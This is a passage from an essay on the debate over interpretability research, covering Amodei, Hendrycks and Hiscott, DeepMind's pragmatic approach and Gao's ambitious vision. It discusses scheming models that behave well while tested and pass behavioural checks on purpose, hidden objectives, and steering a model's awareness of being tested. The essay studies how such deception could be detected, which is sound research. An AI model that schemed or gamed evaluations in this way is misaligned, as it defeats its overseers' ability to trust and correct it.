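These disappointments have led to a dispute about interpretability research as a whole. In April 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for more of it, partly because the law requires decisions in some assessments to be explainable. Training data would often be a poor basis for such an explanation, since they can't explain why the same model accepts one applicant and rejects another.

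Hendrycks and Hiscott replied to Amodei the following month. They argue that language models are complex systems, like the weather, and that meteorologists don't make forecasts by following every molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp may have to fit into a paragraph. They also argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, it should have been possible to build a much smaller model. A short explanation will also leave out exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases.

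The compression argument, like Lillicrap and Kording's argument about compactness, gives reason to doubt that an explanation of a large model can be both short and complete, but not that a single behaviour can be explained. The point about exceptions is stronger, but it applies equally to summaries of the training data.

Hendrycks and Hiscott favour *representation engineering*, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons instead of tracing individual neurons and circuits. They say they have used it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. The method still relies on evidence from inside the network rather than on training data, so the disagreement is mainly about the level of detail at which to look. Williams and colleagues make a related point in response to the charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist. They argue that mechanisms exist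 at many levels, from molecules to ecosystems, and that a mechanistic explanation doesn't have to use the lowest one.

The DeepMind team reached a more moderate position. It had hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, but was disappointed by its own and others' progress. One difficulty is self-repair: when researchers ablate one part of a network, other parts compensate, so the ablation reveals less than it should. The team now chooses practical problems, tries the simplest method first, and measures success by performance on a task. It still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, but prefers to build a suitable dataset when researchers already know what they want to study. It still wants some researchers to pursue complete reverse-engineering, as one approach among several.

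*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this standard will favour the wrong research. If internal methods have to compete with simple black-box methods on every task, the work that survives will be whatever improved a score, and it may not help anyone understand the model. This could well happen with badly chosen tasks. But the DeepMind team counts the Marks game as a suitable task, and it is hard to see how an auditor could find a hidden objective without understanding something about the model. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* worries more broadly that scientists can seldom say in advance how their discoveries will be used; Darwin, for example, couldn't have justified his work by its uses within ten years.

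Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues mainly that understanding matters most when people can't distinguish between hypotheses from behaviour alone, as when a model might be *scheming* (behaving well for now to pursue some other aim later). He compares outside tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger shows the programmer many mistaken assumptions at once. He also argues that people who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it is about to stop working, a concern because future models may be very different from present ones.

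Gao thinks the field has made more progress than its critics admit. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain one simple behaviour in a small model, and their explanation left out the MLPs. His team has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (a channel is a small part of a head). But they did this in models they had trained to be easier to interpret, so the results are not fully comparable. It is not yet known whether the method will work on the models people use.

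A commenter on Gao's post questions whether the goal is possible. To be certain that a model isn't scheming, an auditor would have to show that no structure in the network makes the explanation wrong, which requires knowing the whole network. If the auditor settles for less than certainty, the ambitious programme starts to look like the pragmatic one.

The case of a scheming model is still the best argument that safety requires internal evidence. Training data can't rule out scheming, because networks trained on the same data can behave differently in situations the data don't cover. Behavioural tests can't rule it out either, because a schemer would deliberately pass them. Steering Sonnet 4.5 to be less aware of being tested is a small example of how internal evidence can help, but present methods may not be able to provide the evidence that safety requires. Gao himself says that every existing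 technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures devised so far, so researchers have to track their progress with weaker ones.
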